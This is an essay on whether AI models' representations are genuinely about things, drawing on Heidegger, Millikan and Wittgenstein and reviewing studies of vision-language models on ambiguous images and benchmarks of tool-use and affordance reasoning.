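In *How Do We Ground 'Grounding'?* (2026), Florin Cojocariu, a philosophy student in Bucharest, gives a reply closer to Heidegger's. A frog whose detector misfires goes hungry, so evolution favored detectors that helped frogs feed. Developers test a language model by what human raters think of its text, so he says the model borrows its connection to the world from the raters. He also thinks words depend on earlier encounters with things. A child's dealings with cats are full of feeling and concern before she learns the word "cat". She can then use the word for the cat in front of her, and later in general statements such as "cats are mammals". On his account, language models have only the general use.

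Cojocariu identifies a real difference, and Coelho Mollo and Millière accept that a language model differs from animals in depending completely on other people's contact with the world. But this dependence doesn't obviously prevent reference. A person blind from birth has never seen red, yet she seems to be talking about the colour when she says that blood is red. Cojocariu could answer that she has encountered plenty of other things, which a text-only model hasn't. He would then need to explain why having a language at all requires some encounters with things, when using a particular word doesn't require encountering what it refers to.

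The same expression can refer to different things on different occasions, and *The outputs of LLMs are meaningless* argues that only a speaker's intentions determine which. If a chatbot writes that Paris is hot in August, "Paris" could refer to the city in France or the one in Texas, and the paper holds that language models have no intentions to settle the matter. Someone who thinks the outputs are meaningful can reply that an earlier mention of Dallas changes the model's internal states, which in turn affect what it writes about Paris. These states function partly as an intention would, but a critic may reasonably require more, such as an aim to tell somebody something.

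A different approach grants that the outputs are useful and denies that models solve the grounding problem at all. Floridi, Jia and Tohmé (2025), in *A Categorical Analysis of Large Language Models*, use category theory, a branch of mathematics that describes objects and the arrows between them, to compare two routes to a claim about the world. On one route, a person consults texts and interprets them. On the other, she prompts a model and interprets its output. They call the model's route sound for a situation *h* if

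*P*_AI(*h*) ⊆ *P*_human(*h*)

Here *h* is what the person knows and wants to find out. *P*_human(*h*) is the set of claims an ideally careful person could draw from reliable texts, and *P*_AI(*h*) is the set the user draws from the model's output. The symbol ⊆ means that every claim in the model's set is also in the human set. Any extra claim is a hallucination, even if it is true. If two users type the same question about Paris but mean different cities, the model can avoid any risk of error for either user only by stating what is true of both cities.

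People also have an arrow for direct experience of the world, which the model lacks. Floridi and colleagues conclude that language models *circumvent* the grounding problem by using content that people have already grounded. The mathematics doesn't establish this, because the model's route includes a step in which the user gives the output its meaning. Floridi and colleagues therefore assume from the start that the output needs an interpreter. Their framework is more useful as a definition of when an answer is reliable.

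According to both papers, models depend on human contact with the world, and much of the disagreement over "solving" and "circumventing" is about what to call this dependence. One real difference is over what would follow if every human died and a model went on producing text about uranium. For Coelho Mollo and Millière, some of the model's states could still be about uranium, whereas for Floridi and his co-authors, nobody would be left to give the text a meaning. No test of the output could decide between these views, since the text would be the same either way.

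*Meaning and understanding in large language models* (2023) discusses what referential grounding would provide if it isn't evidence of understanding. It would provide original intentionality, which Searle denied to programs, but only a modest kind that the frog's signal also has. Coelho Mollo and Millière explicitly say that this kind doesn't imply a mind.

### Whether aboutness needs a world

Heidegger would say that all these accounts take for granted something that intentionality depends on. In his 1927 lectures, he held that a person can be directed at a particular thing only because she already has a world in which it makes sense. On this view, nothing can be about a hammer, rather than a lump of steel on a stick, unless hammering has a place in somebody's life.

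Millikan's treatment of the frog partly supports Heidegger. To decide what the frog's signal represents, she has to consider what it is for: the signal directs the tongue, the tongue catches food, and food keeps the frog alive. This resembles Heidegger's chain from the hammer to the shelter. But her chain ends in survival and reproduction, and she thinks a history of selection explains it without anyone having to understand it. She explains the functions of tools and words in a similar way, since people go on making hammers because earlier ones drove nails. If she is right, a theory of functions would have to explain significance, and could not treat it as a condition for having functions.

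Heideggerians have to show that a state can't be about anything without a world, not just that human thoughts always come with one. The frog is a problem for them because if its signal can be mistaken about food, then a state can be about something without a world. If they deny that the signal can be mistaken, they need another account of what biologists describe when they say that the frog has made a mistake.

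Millikan and Dretske have to show how states with functions could amount to taking a hammer as a hammer, as part of a job involving nails, boards and other people. Millikan made a start by noting that the frog's signal both represents food and directs the tongue to strike. This is close to what Dreyfus calls a solicitation, but a signal that always triggers the same strike lacks the flexibility he had in mind. Dennett has to show that there is no further difference between an agent that cares about its party and one whose behavior we can merely predict by treating it as if it cared.

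Some of the dispute is only over words. A Heideggerian and a follower of Dretske might agree on what the frog's cells respond to, how they evolved and what the frog can't do. If they still argue about whether the signal is "about" flies, the follower of Dretske is using the word for tracking that can go wrong, and the Heideggerian for taking something as something. The dispute is over more than words if one of them thinks that enough tracking of the right kind would amount to taking something as something. That philosopher should then say what abilities such tracking would bring, such as seeing that a stone will do when the hammer is missing. An opponent who finds a machine with those abilities and still denies that it takes the stone as a hammer has to say what the machine lacks and why aboutness requires it.

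## Experiments on whether vision-language models see an image as something

Tracking and taking-as are hard to test separately, because what a person takes a thing as usually changes only when the thing does. Ambiguous pictures are an exception, because what the viewer sees can change while the picture stays the same. The duck-rabbit is a line drawing of an animal's head with two long shapes on one side, which can be seen as a duck's bill or a rabbit's ears. Giardino and Wöpking, in *Aspect seeing and mathematical representations*, describe it as one picture that gives two visual experiences, which the viewer can't have at the same time.

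The drawing dates from the 1890s, but *Philosophical Investigations* (1953), by the Austrian philosopher Ludwig Wittgenstein, made it famous among philosophers. According to Baz, in *Aspect perception*, Wittgenstein was occupied with the topic of seeing something as something for at least the last two decades of his life.

### Labelling a picture and seeing it change

A program could label the duck-rabbit drawing "duck" just by comparing its outline with stored drawings. Settling on a reading takes more, because the system has to interpret the rest of the picture to match. If the animal is a duck, the long shapes are a bill and it faces the way they point, but if it is a rabbit, they are ears and it faces the other way. Noticing a switch between readings is harder still, because the viewer has to see that the picture now looks different although the lines haven't moved.

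Wittgenstein imagined "aspect-blind" people, who could recognise a drawing of a cube and even build a box from it, but would never see the drawing switch from one view to the other. They would pass any test that required only labels.

Wittgenstein's seeing-as resembles Heidegger's as-structure in that both philosophers reject the idea that people normally see neutral shapes first and interpret them afterwards. But Wittgenstein thought it would be odd to look at the cutlery on a table and say "now I'm seeing this as a fork". The phrase fits when the object can also be seen as something else. Heidegger's as-structure covers the fork too, because the person who picks it up already understands it as something to eat with, though Dreyfus doubted that smooth use involves any "as".

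In *On Being in the World*, Mulhall (1990) connects the two through what he calls continuous aspect perception. On this view, the sudden switch is a rare event that draws attention to something people do all the time, much as a broken hammer draws attention to the workshop. *Aesthetics and a Secondary Use of ‚Meaning‘?* discusses Justin Good's objection that this step from the rare case to the ordinary one turns remarks about how we use words into a metaphysical claim.

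The duck-rabbit also differs from a tool in that people only look at it, and nothing goes wrong whichever animal they see. Heidegger would probably say that someone who stares at a drawing and waits for it to flip has stepped back from everyday dealings with things. So even a model that saw the duck-rabbit exactly as people do might not take a hammer as a hammer.

### Twelve models in 2024

Panagopoulou, Melkin and Callison-Burch (2024) carried out the first large test in *Evaluating Vision-Language Models on Bistable Images*. They collected 29 *bistable* images, which have two competing readings. These included versions of the duck-rabbit, a vase that can also be seen as two faces in profile, a woman who can look young or old, and the Necker cube, a wireframe cube that can seem to be viewed from above or below. They made 116 altered versions of each image by changing its brightness, tinting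 it or rotating it, and tested twelve models from six families.

One study showed vision-language models ambiguous images, such as the duck-rabbit, and compared how probable each model found the labels for the two readings. Most models clearly preferred one reading, usually the duck over the rabbit, the two faces over the vase, and the cube seen from above over the cube seen from below. Changing the brightness or tint made little difference to most models, while rotating the image made more.

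The language component greatly affected the models' preferences. Models trained on the same images and captions but built on different language models sometimes had nearly opposite preferences. Replacing "beggar" with a less common synonym, "panhandler", shifted the models strongly towards the other reading of that picture, a face. Most models kept similar preferences even when the tint was so strong that the image was a single colour. Such an image no longer showed a duck or anything else, so the preference must have come from the words.

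The models also matched people poorly. In an earlier experiment, 70 people looked at eight versions of the vase, and they tended to see the vase in some versions and the faces in others. No model reproduced this pattern. For the other images, the human comparison included only three students, so it is weak evidence.

These models are now old. The studies published in 2026 also use small models, mostly from 2023 and 2024, partly because researchers can examine and alter a model's internal states only if its developer has released it. So none of the results is direct evidence of how the best current systems handle ambiguous pictures.

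### Looking inside with a sparse autoencoder

*Vision-Language Asymmetry in Bistable Image Captioning* (Agate, 2026) examines where in a model the choice between duck and rabbit happens. Agate tested LLaVA-1.6-7B, which has a vision component, CLIP, and a language component, Vicuna. The model wrote 40 captions for each of 83 bistable images, 3,320 in all. Most of the images came from *AmbiBench*, a larger set of ambiguous images. The prompts were neutral, such as "What is in this image?", and another language model sorted the captions by which interpretation of the image they gave.

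For 38 images, the captions strongly favoured one reading. For ten others, at least 95% of the captions gave neither reading, for example by describing a "wireframe drawing of a cube". Agate then asked the model questions like "Is this an X or a Y?" about these ten, and it chose a reading every time. Its choices split about evenly for the three Necker cubes and unevenly for the other seven.

To look inside, Agate used a *sparse autoencoder*, a second network that breaks a model's internal state into simpler parts. CLIP cuts an image into small patches and represents each one as a list of 1,024 numbers. A single number in the list rarely means anything by itself, because the network spreads information over many of them. The autoencoder learns to rebuild each list *x* as a weighted sum:

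*x* ≈ *b* + *f*₁*d*₁ + *f*₂*d*₂ + … + *f*ₙ*d*ₙ

Here *b* is a fixed starting list, each *d* is a fixed list called a *feature*, and each *f* is how strongly that feature is present in the patch. Agate's autoencoder had 65,536 features but could use only 32 for any one patch. This limit makes the autoencoder sparse, and it makes each feature more likely to stand for something recognisable, such as a rabbit's ear. The sums reproduced 93% of the variation in lists that Agate had set aside for checking.

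Agate then looked for duck features and rabbit features:

1. Collect pictures that clearly show a duck or clearly show a rabbit, mostly from an image generator.
2. Find features that are reliably more active for one animal than the other, and keep the best 15 for each.
3. Show the model an ambiguous picture and average the activity of the duck features and of the rabbit features.
4. Count the rabbit features as active if their average is higher than the median for the clear ducks. Do the reverse for the duck features.

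Agate did the same for the other kinds of picture. The method applied to 69 images, and both sets of features were active for 50 of them.

| Kind of picture | Both readings active |
|---|---|
| Duck-rabbit | 12 of 12 |
| Necker cube | 13 of 14 |
| Young or old woman | 7 of 8 |
| Face hidden in a scene | 10 of 15 |
| Vase or two faces | 7 of 16 |
| Staircase from above or below | 1 of 4 |

The threshold for "active" is low. About half the clear duck pictures would also count as having active rabbit features, so we should expect both sets of features to be active in roughly half of unambiguous pictures. The 50 of 69 is higher than that, but not dramatically, and the vase pictures show nothing unusual. The duck-rabbit result is much stronger, although the 12 images are versions of one idea and so aren't independent. Many of them are also drawings, while the clear ducks and rabbits were mostly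 photograph-like scenes of ponds and fields, so the difference in style might explain some of the activity.

### Pushing the model towards the rabbit

Agate also tried to change the captions by *steering*, which means adding a feature's list of numbers to the model's internal state while it runs. For the duck-rabbit, Agate averaged the lists for the 15 rabbit features into one list, *v*, and replaced each patch's *x* with *x* + α*v*, varying the strength α from 0.5 to 16. Agate accepted a result only if the caption stayed about as fluent as before.

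Without steering, about 92% of the duck-rabbit captions described a duck. At the highest steering strength, four of the twelve captions, one per picture, described a rabbit, and two already did at the weakest strength. For the hidden faces, steering raised the share of captions that mentioned the face from 30% to 60%, but steering towards the background never raised the background's share above its initial 50%.

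Agate tried steering on seven pictures of the young or old woman, in both directions and at six strengths, but no caption specified whether she was young or old. Steering did have some effect, because at full strength one caption described an exaggerated eyelash and a large, feathery hair accessory.

Agate concludes that the vision component passes on both readings of the image, and that the language component then selects one or does not choose between them.

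Part of this conclusion follows from how LLaVA works and didn't need an experiment. Its vision component processes the picture without access to the question, so its output is the same for "What is in this image?" and "Is she young or old?". If only the question changes, any change in the answer must come from a later stage.

Captions are also a poor test of whether LLaVA sees the woman as young or old. A caption for a duck almost has to name an animal, but people often describe women without mentioning their age. A person who clearly sees an old woman might still write "a drawing of a woman in a headscarf". So steering may have failed to flip these captions only because LLaVA rarely mentions age in them. Agate could check this by showing LLaVA a picture of a woman who is plainly old, steering it towards "young", and then asking it her age. Agate acknowledges that it also lacks a comparison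 with randomly chosen features and covers only one model.

Ta, Nguyen and colleagues (2026), in *Visual Semantic Entropy*, found that models answer confidently about ambiguous images partly because their visual representations are overconfident, so repeated answers to the same question hardly vary. This suggests that a model's vision stage can favour one answer before the language stage begins. The study looked at visual ambiguity in general, so its result doesn't directly contradict Agate's.

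### Seeing-as or only reporting?

Agate describes the gap between the two stages as a way to study Wittgenstein's distinction between seeing and seeing-as. The neutral prompt is supposed to bring out what the model sees, and the forced choice what it sees the image as. Agate explicitly doesn't claim that LLaVA experiences aspects.

This doesn't match the human case very well. Someone looking at a Necker cube may see it from above the whole time and still say "a cube" when asked what is in the picture, because the viewpoint didn't seem worth mentioning. If we then ask "from above or below?", they report what they were already seeing, so their answer changes without any change in how they see the cube. The second question also demands one of two answers, so a model that had settled on neither would still have to pick one. The contrast between the prompts is therefore evidence about what the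 model reports, rather than how it sees the image.

The internal measurements could be more informative because they don't depend on the model's answers. But finding both duck and rabbit features active wouldn't show that the model sees the image in two ways, since an unambiguous picture of a duck next to a rabbit would activate both sets too. We also need a way to test whether the model represents the duck-rabbit as a single animal that could be either.

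### Comparing models with people in 2026

Takatsuki, Doi and colleagues (2026) made this comparison in *(How) Do MLLMs Report Bistable Images Like Humans?* They tested five LLaVA models in detail and checked the behavioural results on four others. They measured whether changes to the picture or the question could shift a model's answer (*modulability*) and whether the model named only one animal at a time (*exclusivity*).

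Testing a model on famous pictures is risky because it may have read about them. *Vision-Language Models Reproduce a Human Mental-Extrapolation Bias in the Watanabe Illusion* (2026) found that Claude Opus 4.7 and GPT-5.5 named three classic illusions correctly every time, while four models never named the obscure Watanabe illusion in 80 attempts. Takatsuki and colleagues therefore used an image generator to make 50 new pictures that look like a duck at one angle and a rabbit when turned 90 degrees. An AI model, rather than people, checked that both animals were recognisable.

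Rotating the pictures changed the models' answers much as it changes people's. A slight turn was enough to make the models prefer the rabbit in the classic drawing, and for 37 to 44 of the new pictures, depending on the model, the answer flipped at a definite angle. A red circle near the rabbit's mouth made the LLaVA models more likely to answer rabbit, and one near the duck's beak had the opposite effect. The circled areas roughly match where people look when they report each animal. The other four models responded to the circles less consistently.

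Hints in the question also affected the answer. "It starts with 'r'" and "It's Easter" both favoured the rabbit, and the Easter effect fits an older finding that people see the rabbit more often at Easter. The effect of hints depended on the picture. In one model, hints about the first letter raised the probability of the hinted animal to between 0.23 and 0.43 for ambiguous pictures, but only to between 0.03 and 0.05 when the picture plainly showed the other animal. This is better evidence than the 2024 study offered that the image limits what the language component can do. But "It's not Easter" didn't reverse the preference for the rabbit, which looks more like word association than an understanding of the hint.

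To measure exclusivity, the researchers had each model continue the phrase "I see a" and examined its eight most likely continuations. In the five LLaVA models, continuations that named more than one animal had at most 12% of the probability for the new ambiguous pictures, but at least 98% for pictures of a duck and a rabbit side by side. The same models counted one object in the ambiguous pictures and two in the side-by-side ones. So they don't simply report every animal whose features are present.

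The researchers traced this back to the models' internal states. They took the model's internal values for single image patches in a side-by-side picture and copied them into an ambiguous one. A few patches made the model more likely to answer "2" when asked how many objects there were, and mostly the same patches made it more likely to continue with "and" after naming the first animal. This suggests that LLaVA names one animal partly because it represents one object, which is closer to settling on one interpretation of the picture than anything in the earlier studies.

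Their results also qualify Agate's conclusion. When they rotated the picture, the balance between patches that suggested a bird and patches that suggested a rabbit roughly followed the final answer. The visual evidence therefore helps determine which reading the model gives, even if the language component makes the final choice. Hints in the question, by contrast, mainly affected how the models processed the text. In the model the researchers studied most closely, changes in how the text drew on the image accounted for only about 3% of the hints' effect. A person who hears "rabbit" often looks again and then sees the ears, but these models mostly changed their answer without doing anything comparable.

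Takatsuki and colleagues recruited no participants and relied on published findings for the human comparison, so the similarities are mostly in the direction of the effects, not their size. Exclusivity is also different in people, who can't see both animals at once but can easily say "it's a duck or a rabbit" because they remember the other reading. A model that names only the duck may be doing less than a person does. The researchers say that similar reports aren't evidence of similar experience.

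### Switching without a prompt

People who keep looking at a Necker cube see it flip back and forth, even if they try to hold one view. *Perceptual multistability* (2025) notes that people have only limited control over this switching, and describes two common measures of it, how long each reading lasts and how often the readings switch. None of the three studies of bistable images found spontaneous switching in a model. The models received a still picture and produced an answer, so they had no period of continued viewing in which a switch could happen.

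Asking a model the same question repeatedly isn't a substitute. Suppose it answers "above" or "below" with equal probability each time, independently of its earlier answers. Half of its runs of identical answers will have a length of one, a quarter a length of two and an eighth a length of three, so the shortest runs are the most common. By contrast, most human readings last for some typical time, and very short ones are uncommon. *A Hierarchical Energy-Based Model for Multimodal Cognition* (2026) predicts the human pattern from a system that rests in one of two valleys until random noise pushes it into the other. It also predicts that long periods tend to follow long periods.

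Matching these statistics wouldn't be enough either, since an engineer could program a chatbot to change its answer on a realistic schedule. Takatsuki and colleagues suggest studying models that choose where to zoom or crop, because such a model could gather new evidence from an unchanging picture and revise its reading. They also suggest turning a picture slowly in each direction. If a model kept seeing the duck for longer when it had started with the duck, its earlier reading would be affecting its current one.

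Noticing the switch from duck to rabbit is a further step. A model can write "now it looks like a rabbit" because it has read many descriptions of the duck-rabbit. It would be more interesting if a model called a new picture a duck, returned to it during another task, found the rabbit without a hint, and worked out that the picture itself hadn't changed.

### A reading that changes what happens next

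Another test would check whether a reading affects more than the label a model produces. Researchers could steer the model's vision component towards the rabbit and then, in separate conversations, ask which way the animal is facing, where its mouth is and what to feed it. They would have to leave the words "duck" and "rabbit" out of the questions and stop the model from naming the animal first, because its later answers could otherwise follow from the word alone. If the answers changed together, the reading would be affecting how the model dealt with the whole picture. This would be good evidence that the model had settled on a reading. It would also be somewhat closer to Heidegger's "as", which shows in what a person goes on to do.

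None of the three studies ran this test. The nearest result is Agate's caption about the eyelash and the hair accessory, where steering changed several details of the woman but never her age. Takatsuki and colleagues also come close, since a model's count of the objects correlates with how many animals it names. But counting and naming are both ways of describing a picture. A robot carrying a cup up an ambiguous staircase would have to choose where to step, and its reading of the staircase could prove wrong for the task.

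## Tests of whether AI systems grasp what things are for

Understanding of what tools are for is easier to test than seeing-as, because a wrong idea of a tool's use can ruin a job, while nothing goes wrong if someone sees the duck-rabbit drawing as a rabbit. But a system could connect hammers with nails just because people often write the two words together, so a good test needs pairings that hardly anyone has written about.

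### A pillow full of leaves

Glenberg and Robertson (2000), in *Symbol Grounding and Meaning*, wrote 18 scenarios for this purpose. In one of them, Marissa has gone camping without her pillow, so she fills an old sweater with clothes, leaves or water. Clothes are the ordinary choice, leaves are unusual but would work, and water would run out of the sweater.

They compared people's judgements with *latent semantic analysis*, which derives word meanings from statistics. It counts how often each word occurs in each of tens of thousands of texts, then compresses the counts into a vector, a list of a few hundred numbers, for each word. Words that occur in similar texts get vectors that point in similar directions. The cosine of the angle between two vectors is near 1 for closely related words and near 0 for unrelated ones. The cosine between "pillow" and "clothes" was 0.24, compared with 0.08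 for "leaves" and 0.06 for "water", so the statistics gave almost no reason to prefer leaves to water.

Students rated each version from 1 (virtual nonsense) to 7 (completely sensible). Those who did this task first gave the ordinary uses an average of 6.10, the unusual but workable ones 4.32 and the useless ones 1.31. The cosines didn't predict the ratings, but how easily people could imagine the scene did.

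A second experiment put the same object in one sentence that made sense and another that didn't. Kate can get down on her hands and knees to scrape beer stains off a floor tile, but not off a ceiling tile. She can, however, use a broom to reach gum on a ceiling tile. People found these sentences easy to tell apart too, so they weren't just reacting to odd words. The experiment also tests whether a judgement depends on the rest of the situation, the second of the five differences between use and bare response.

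Glenberg and Robertson think a reader connects words with things, works out what those things let a particular body do, and checks whether the actions fit together. For example, Erik can't dry his feet with ordinary glasses, but he could with a huge pair made of sponge. Glenberg and Robertson concluded that word statistics can't capture new situations, even in principle.

Jones, Chang and colleagues (2022), in *Distributional Semantics Still Can't Account for Affordances*, repeated the first experiment with three neural language models. They measured *surprisal*, which is −log₂ *p* for a word to which the model gives probability *p*, so less probable words have higher surprisal. BERT and RoBERTa didn't distinguish workable uses from useless ones. GPT-3 gave the useless ones higher surprisal, which counts against the claim that word statistics can't capture this distinction in principle. But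 GPT-3's surprisal explained only 13% of the variation in new participants' ratings, while whether a use was workable explained 34%.

Surprisal is an awkward measure, though, because people may rarely write about a sensible use. *Not quite Sherlock Holmes* (2025) reports that language models' predictions don't reliably separate impossible events from improbable ones. A person who would never have thought of the leaves can still see that they would work, so it is fairer to ask a model directly for its judgement. Even then, older models made strange mistakes. The Decoder's *Why ChatGPT and other language AIs don't know what they're saying* reports that, for holding water, GPT-4 preferred a cup with the bottom cut off to a light bulb with the bottom cut off, although the bulb would make a small bowl if turned upside down.

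### Replacing a missing tool

Gjerde, Cheung and Lagnado (2025), in *Reasoning about Affordances*, asked people and models to choose a substitute for a missing tool in 20 tasks. For example, the right substitute for a hammer was a saucepan. The wrong choices included a screwdriver and a saw, which people associate much more closely with hammers, so choosing by association would tend to give the wrong answer. One version offered nine objects instead of four, and another showed the four objects as pictures.

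| | Four objects | Nine objects | Four pictures |
|---|---|---|---|
| People | 88% | 79% | 85% |
| GPT-4o | 81% | 71% | 83% |
| GPT-4o, told to assess each object first | 86% | not tested | 83% |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 75% | 65% | 47% |
| GPT-3.5 | 47% | 35% | not tested |

When GPT-4o assessed each object first, its score on the four-object version didn't differ significantly from people's. The models' explanations are more informative than their scores. Asked how to carry water without a glass, GPT-3.5 rejected a swimming cap because caps keep water out. GPT-4o answered that an upside-down cap would keep water in. It also chose a wig for sweeping the floor, because the strands could work like bristles.

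Both GPT models did badly when asked to choose a tool for cutting a cucumber into cubes without a knife. The right answer was a ruler, which 80% of people chose, but the models usually chose a peeler because a ruler isn't sharp. Gjerde and his co-authors suggest that it may be hard to know how little sharpness is needed to cut a cucumber without having handled such things. This explanation is plausible, but it rests on one question.

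It also isn't clear that people solve these tasks by drawing on bodily experience. *Embodied, Situated, and Grounded Intelligence* (2022), a workshop report, describes Glenberg's hypothesis that people often understand what they can do with an object by simulating the scene, including what they would sense and how they would move. In Gjerde's study, 65% of people said they had pictured the task, 23% said they had reasoned about the objects' properties, and 12% said they had relied on intuition.

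The test mainly addresses the first difference, whether a system's choices follow what things are for. GPT-4o's answers did in most cases. Each question involves only one job and one missing tool, so the test provides little evidence about how a system keeps track of a larger task.

### Hiding the object's name

A model can often answer "what is a knife for?" from the word "knife" alone. *AFFORDANCE20Q* (Jiang, Yang and colleagues, 2026) hides the object's name in a game of twenty questions. The model being tested sees eight possible uses, such as piercing, and has to work out which one the hidden object has. It may ask only yes-or-no questions about the object's material, shape, size or surface. A second model answers from a list of the object's properties.

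People won 64% of their games. The best of the 15 models, Gemini 2.5 Pro, won 46%, and GPT-5 won 36%. Most of the smaller models did about as well as a program that asks the same 20 questions every time, which won 25%. Jiang and colleagues also replayed 295 of the games as ordinary multiple-choice questions with the name showing. The models got between 55% and 76% of these right, so seeing the name evidently helped them a great deal.

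To find out where the games went wrong, the researchers measured how much each answer narrowed down the uses. They chose ten typical objects for each use and calculated:

gain = Σ *b*ₜ(*a*) log₂ (*b*ₜ(*a*) / *b*ₜ₋₁(*a*))

Here *b*ₜ(*a*) is the share of the typical objects still in play after question *t* that belong to use *a*, and the sum covers all eight uses. If each use starts with a share of 1/8, and the answer "it is made of metal" rules out every object for four uses and none for the other four, the remaining shares each rise to 1/4 and the gain is 4 × ¼ × log₂ 2 = 1. If the next answer rules out half the objects for each remaining use, the shares don't change and the gain is 0, because the player has narrowed down the object without learning more about what it is for.

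The models' gains fell sharply after the fifth question and approached zero, although the models kept asking questions. In one game, a model had enough information after three questions to identify piercing as the answer, but it asked all 20 before guessing.

These results partly measure how well a model plans its questions. Another program, which always picks the question that most reduces its uncertainty about the uses, won 51% of games in under five questions on average. It did better than every model by using the lists of typical objects, so a player can do fairly well at this game without dealing with knives as tools.

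Two further checks suggest that the models weren't simply working out an object's name and recalling its use. When the researchers showed four models the questions and answers from games they had won, the models failed to name the object about 90% of the time. In 30 other games, the researchers changed an object's properties, for example by making a blade soft and flexible. The models chose the object's usual use in at most 17% of these games. Thirty games is a small sample, but the results are better evidence that the models attend to properties than a correct answer about an ordinary knife.

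### Tools in pictures

*PhysToolBench* (Zhang, Chen and colleagues, 2025) tests whether vision-language models can pick out a tool from the objects in front of them, as a robot has to. Each model was given a task and a picture of numbered objects, and had to give the number of each object it needed, or answer "None" if none would work. The table shows the scores of two of the 32 models and the range of scores among five people.

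| Kind of task | Example | GPT-5 | o3 | People |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Recognise an ordinary tool | A kitchen knife for vegetables | 90% | 93% | 92–96% |
| Choose by a particular property | A cast-iron pan for high heat | 64% | 67% | 88–94% |
| Combine objects | Batteries in a remote control | 50% | 47% | 85–91% |
| Notice that a tool won't work | A cracked plunger | 37% | 23% | 90–94% |
| Improvise | A coin for a flat-head screw | 46% | 50% | 82–89% |

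The models were about as good as people at recognising ordinary tools, but much worse at everything that needed more than recognition. By contrast, GPT-4o succeeded at replacing missing tools in Gjerde's study, which used simple pictures and few options.

*Beyond APIs* (Ma, Zhou and colleagues, 2026) used busier scenes, such as workshops and kitchens, with eight or nine tools in each. The model received an instruction like "bond the cracked ceramic fragments" and had to list the tools it would use, in order. An answer counted as correct only if it named exactly the right tools in a workable order. Gemini 3.1 Pro was correct on 21% of the scenes and GPT-5.2 on 11%. Gemini's score was 34.5% when the job needed two tools and 0.5% when it needed six or more.

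Between 42% and 61% of errors came from replacing a correct tool with another of similar function in the same scene. These errors show some grasp of what the tools are for, but not of why the job needs one rather than the other. Some may be reasonable alternatives. The human annotator agreed with the official answers in only 38% of cases, rising to 75% for familiar kinds of task, so the test also measures trade knowledge. Gemini 3.1 Pro was used to help set the correct answers, which may have given it an advantage.

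Ma and colleagues argue that the main obstacle is a lack of practical common sense, not poor perception. As evidence, they point out that a program built only to detect objects found more of the tools than the best model did. But this suggests that the models overlook plainly visible tools. Better evidence for their view is that the models did much worse at planning than at listing the tools in a scene.

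Both benchmarks are relevant to the second difference, since the right tool depends on the job and on what else is available. *Affordance Benchmark for MLLMs* (2025) also includes uses that depend on the time, the culture or the individual. The best model, Gemini 2.0 Pro, got 18% of the questions exactly right, compared with 81–85% for people. Stronger models have come out since all three benchmarks were published, so the gaps may be smaller now.

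### When the tool is broken

The low scores on broken tools are weak evidence that models don't notice breakdowns, because the scores also depend on how readily a model answers "None". The small model Prismatic-7B scored 56% on those questions, higher than GPT-5 or any other model, but Zhang and colleagues found that it tended to answer "None" to everything. It got only 7% of the ordinary questions right. A system could therefore beat GPT-5 on broken tools without looking at the picture. o3 was the best at finding ordinary tools but one of the worst large models at rejecting broken ones. It may have failed to see the crack in the plunger, or it may have been too ready to suggest a plunger for any blocked drain. A fairer test would pair each broken tool with an intact one and give credit only if the model got both right.

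Even a perfect score would show only that a model can spot damage in a photograph. Heidegger's carpenter discovers that her hammer is unusable while she is using it, and the faulty mouse in the psychologists' experiments failed in the middle of a game. Software agents are closer to this situation, because their tools can fail during a task.

A tool's wrong result is harder for an agent to notice when there is no error message, because the agent must have some idea of what the result should be. In *Tools Fail* (2024), Jimin Sun and colleagues gave language models a calculator that silently returned wrong answers. The models often accepted them, even for problems they could solve without a calculator, and did better when told the tool might be wrong. People also trust calculators too much, and the models tested are now old, so this doesn't show that current agents can't notice such faults.

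After noticing a fault, an agent also has to deal with the consequences. Suppose it is preparing invoices and finds that its currency converter has been using last year's rates. Switching to another converter fixes the next invoice, but the agent should also check invoices it has already sent and perhaps tell the customers. A test that scored these further steps would measure both the fourth difference, how the agent responds to breakdown, and the second, how far it keeps track of the rest of the job.

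### Robots with unfamiliar objects

A robot can use the tool it chooses as well as name it. RT-2 picked a rock as a hammer but didn't drive in a nail with it, so that demonstration shows only that it can choose a substitute. Google DeepMind reported that in broader trials, RT-2 succeeded about 62% of the time in situations unlike those in its robot training, compared with 32% for its predecessor.

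In 2025, Physical Intelligence tested a later model, π0.5, in homes that were not in its training data, where it tidied kitchens and bedrooms. Training on images and text from the web helped most with kinds of object missing from the robot's own data, so what the robot could do with an unfamiliar object depended partly on pictures and descriptions that people had made for other purposes. Google DeepMind says that its Gemini Robotics model (2025) adjusts its plan if an object slips from the gripper or someone moves it, which is a response to a disturbance but not to the failure of a tool.

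There is less evidence about improvised tools. Ma and colleagues point out that RoboTool, a system that writes code for robots to use objects creatively, was tested in only six scenarios. Zhang and colleagues also tested some of the vision-language models used in robot systems. PaliGemma, on which the robot model π0 builds, answered under 5% of the questions correctly. It was designed to be trained further for particular tasks, so it may have had trouble with the form of the questions. A robot trained to scoop with a spoon might also scoop well without being able to pick out the right spoon in a numbered picture. That would fit Heidegger's account, on which handling a thing comes before making statements about it.

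Most of the tests ask what a person could do with an object. Glenberg and Robertson stress that the answer depends on the body, because an adult can fend off a dog with a chair that a small child can't lift. An earlier Google system, SayCan, accounted for the robot's own abilities by multiplying the language model's estimate that an action would help by a learned estimate that the robot could carry it out in its current situation. For example, the language model might give 0.6 to wiping up a spill with a cloth and 0.3 to fetching a person, while the robot has a 0.1 chance of wiping successfully and a 0.8 chance of fetching someone. The products are 0.06 and 0.24, so the robot fetches someone. The calculation reflects what the situation affords that particular robot, but it doesn't make a clean floor matter to the robot.

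### Learned association in models and in people

The usual deflationary reading is that models have learned from text which things go with which uses. *A Primer on Computational Semantics for Artificial Intelligence Systems* (2026) says that models learn what objects are for mostly because text mentions it, and leaves open whether a chair means anything to the model. Some older results fit this reading well. *Do Neural Language Representations Learn Physical Commonsense?* (2019) found that text-trained models matched objects with uses about as well as people did, but that people scored about twice as high as the best model at matching uses with physical properties. The deflationary reading would explain this gap, because people often write about sitting on chairs but rarely write that a seat has to be rigid.

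Glenberg and Robertson had to answer a similar objection about people, since their participants might simply have learned that leaves can fill a pillow. They replied that they had invented uses they had seldom or never come across, and that no one would say "leaves" when asked for the first word that "pillow" brings to mind. The same reply works for GPT-4o and the wig. If it shows that people went beyond word association, it should show the same for the model, unless someone finds that the training data described sweeping with wigs.

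"Association" can mean a stored link between two words, which doesn't explain why a model would choose a saucepan over a screwdriver for hammering. It can also mean anything a system has learned from examples, including which properties matter for hammering. That broader meaning would cover a carpenter's skill as well as the models' successes.

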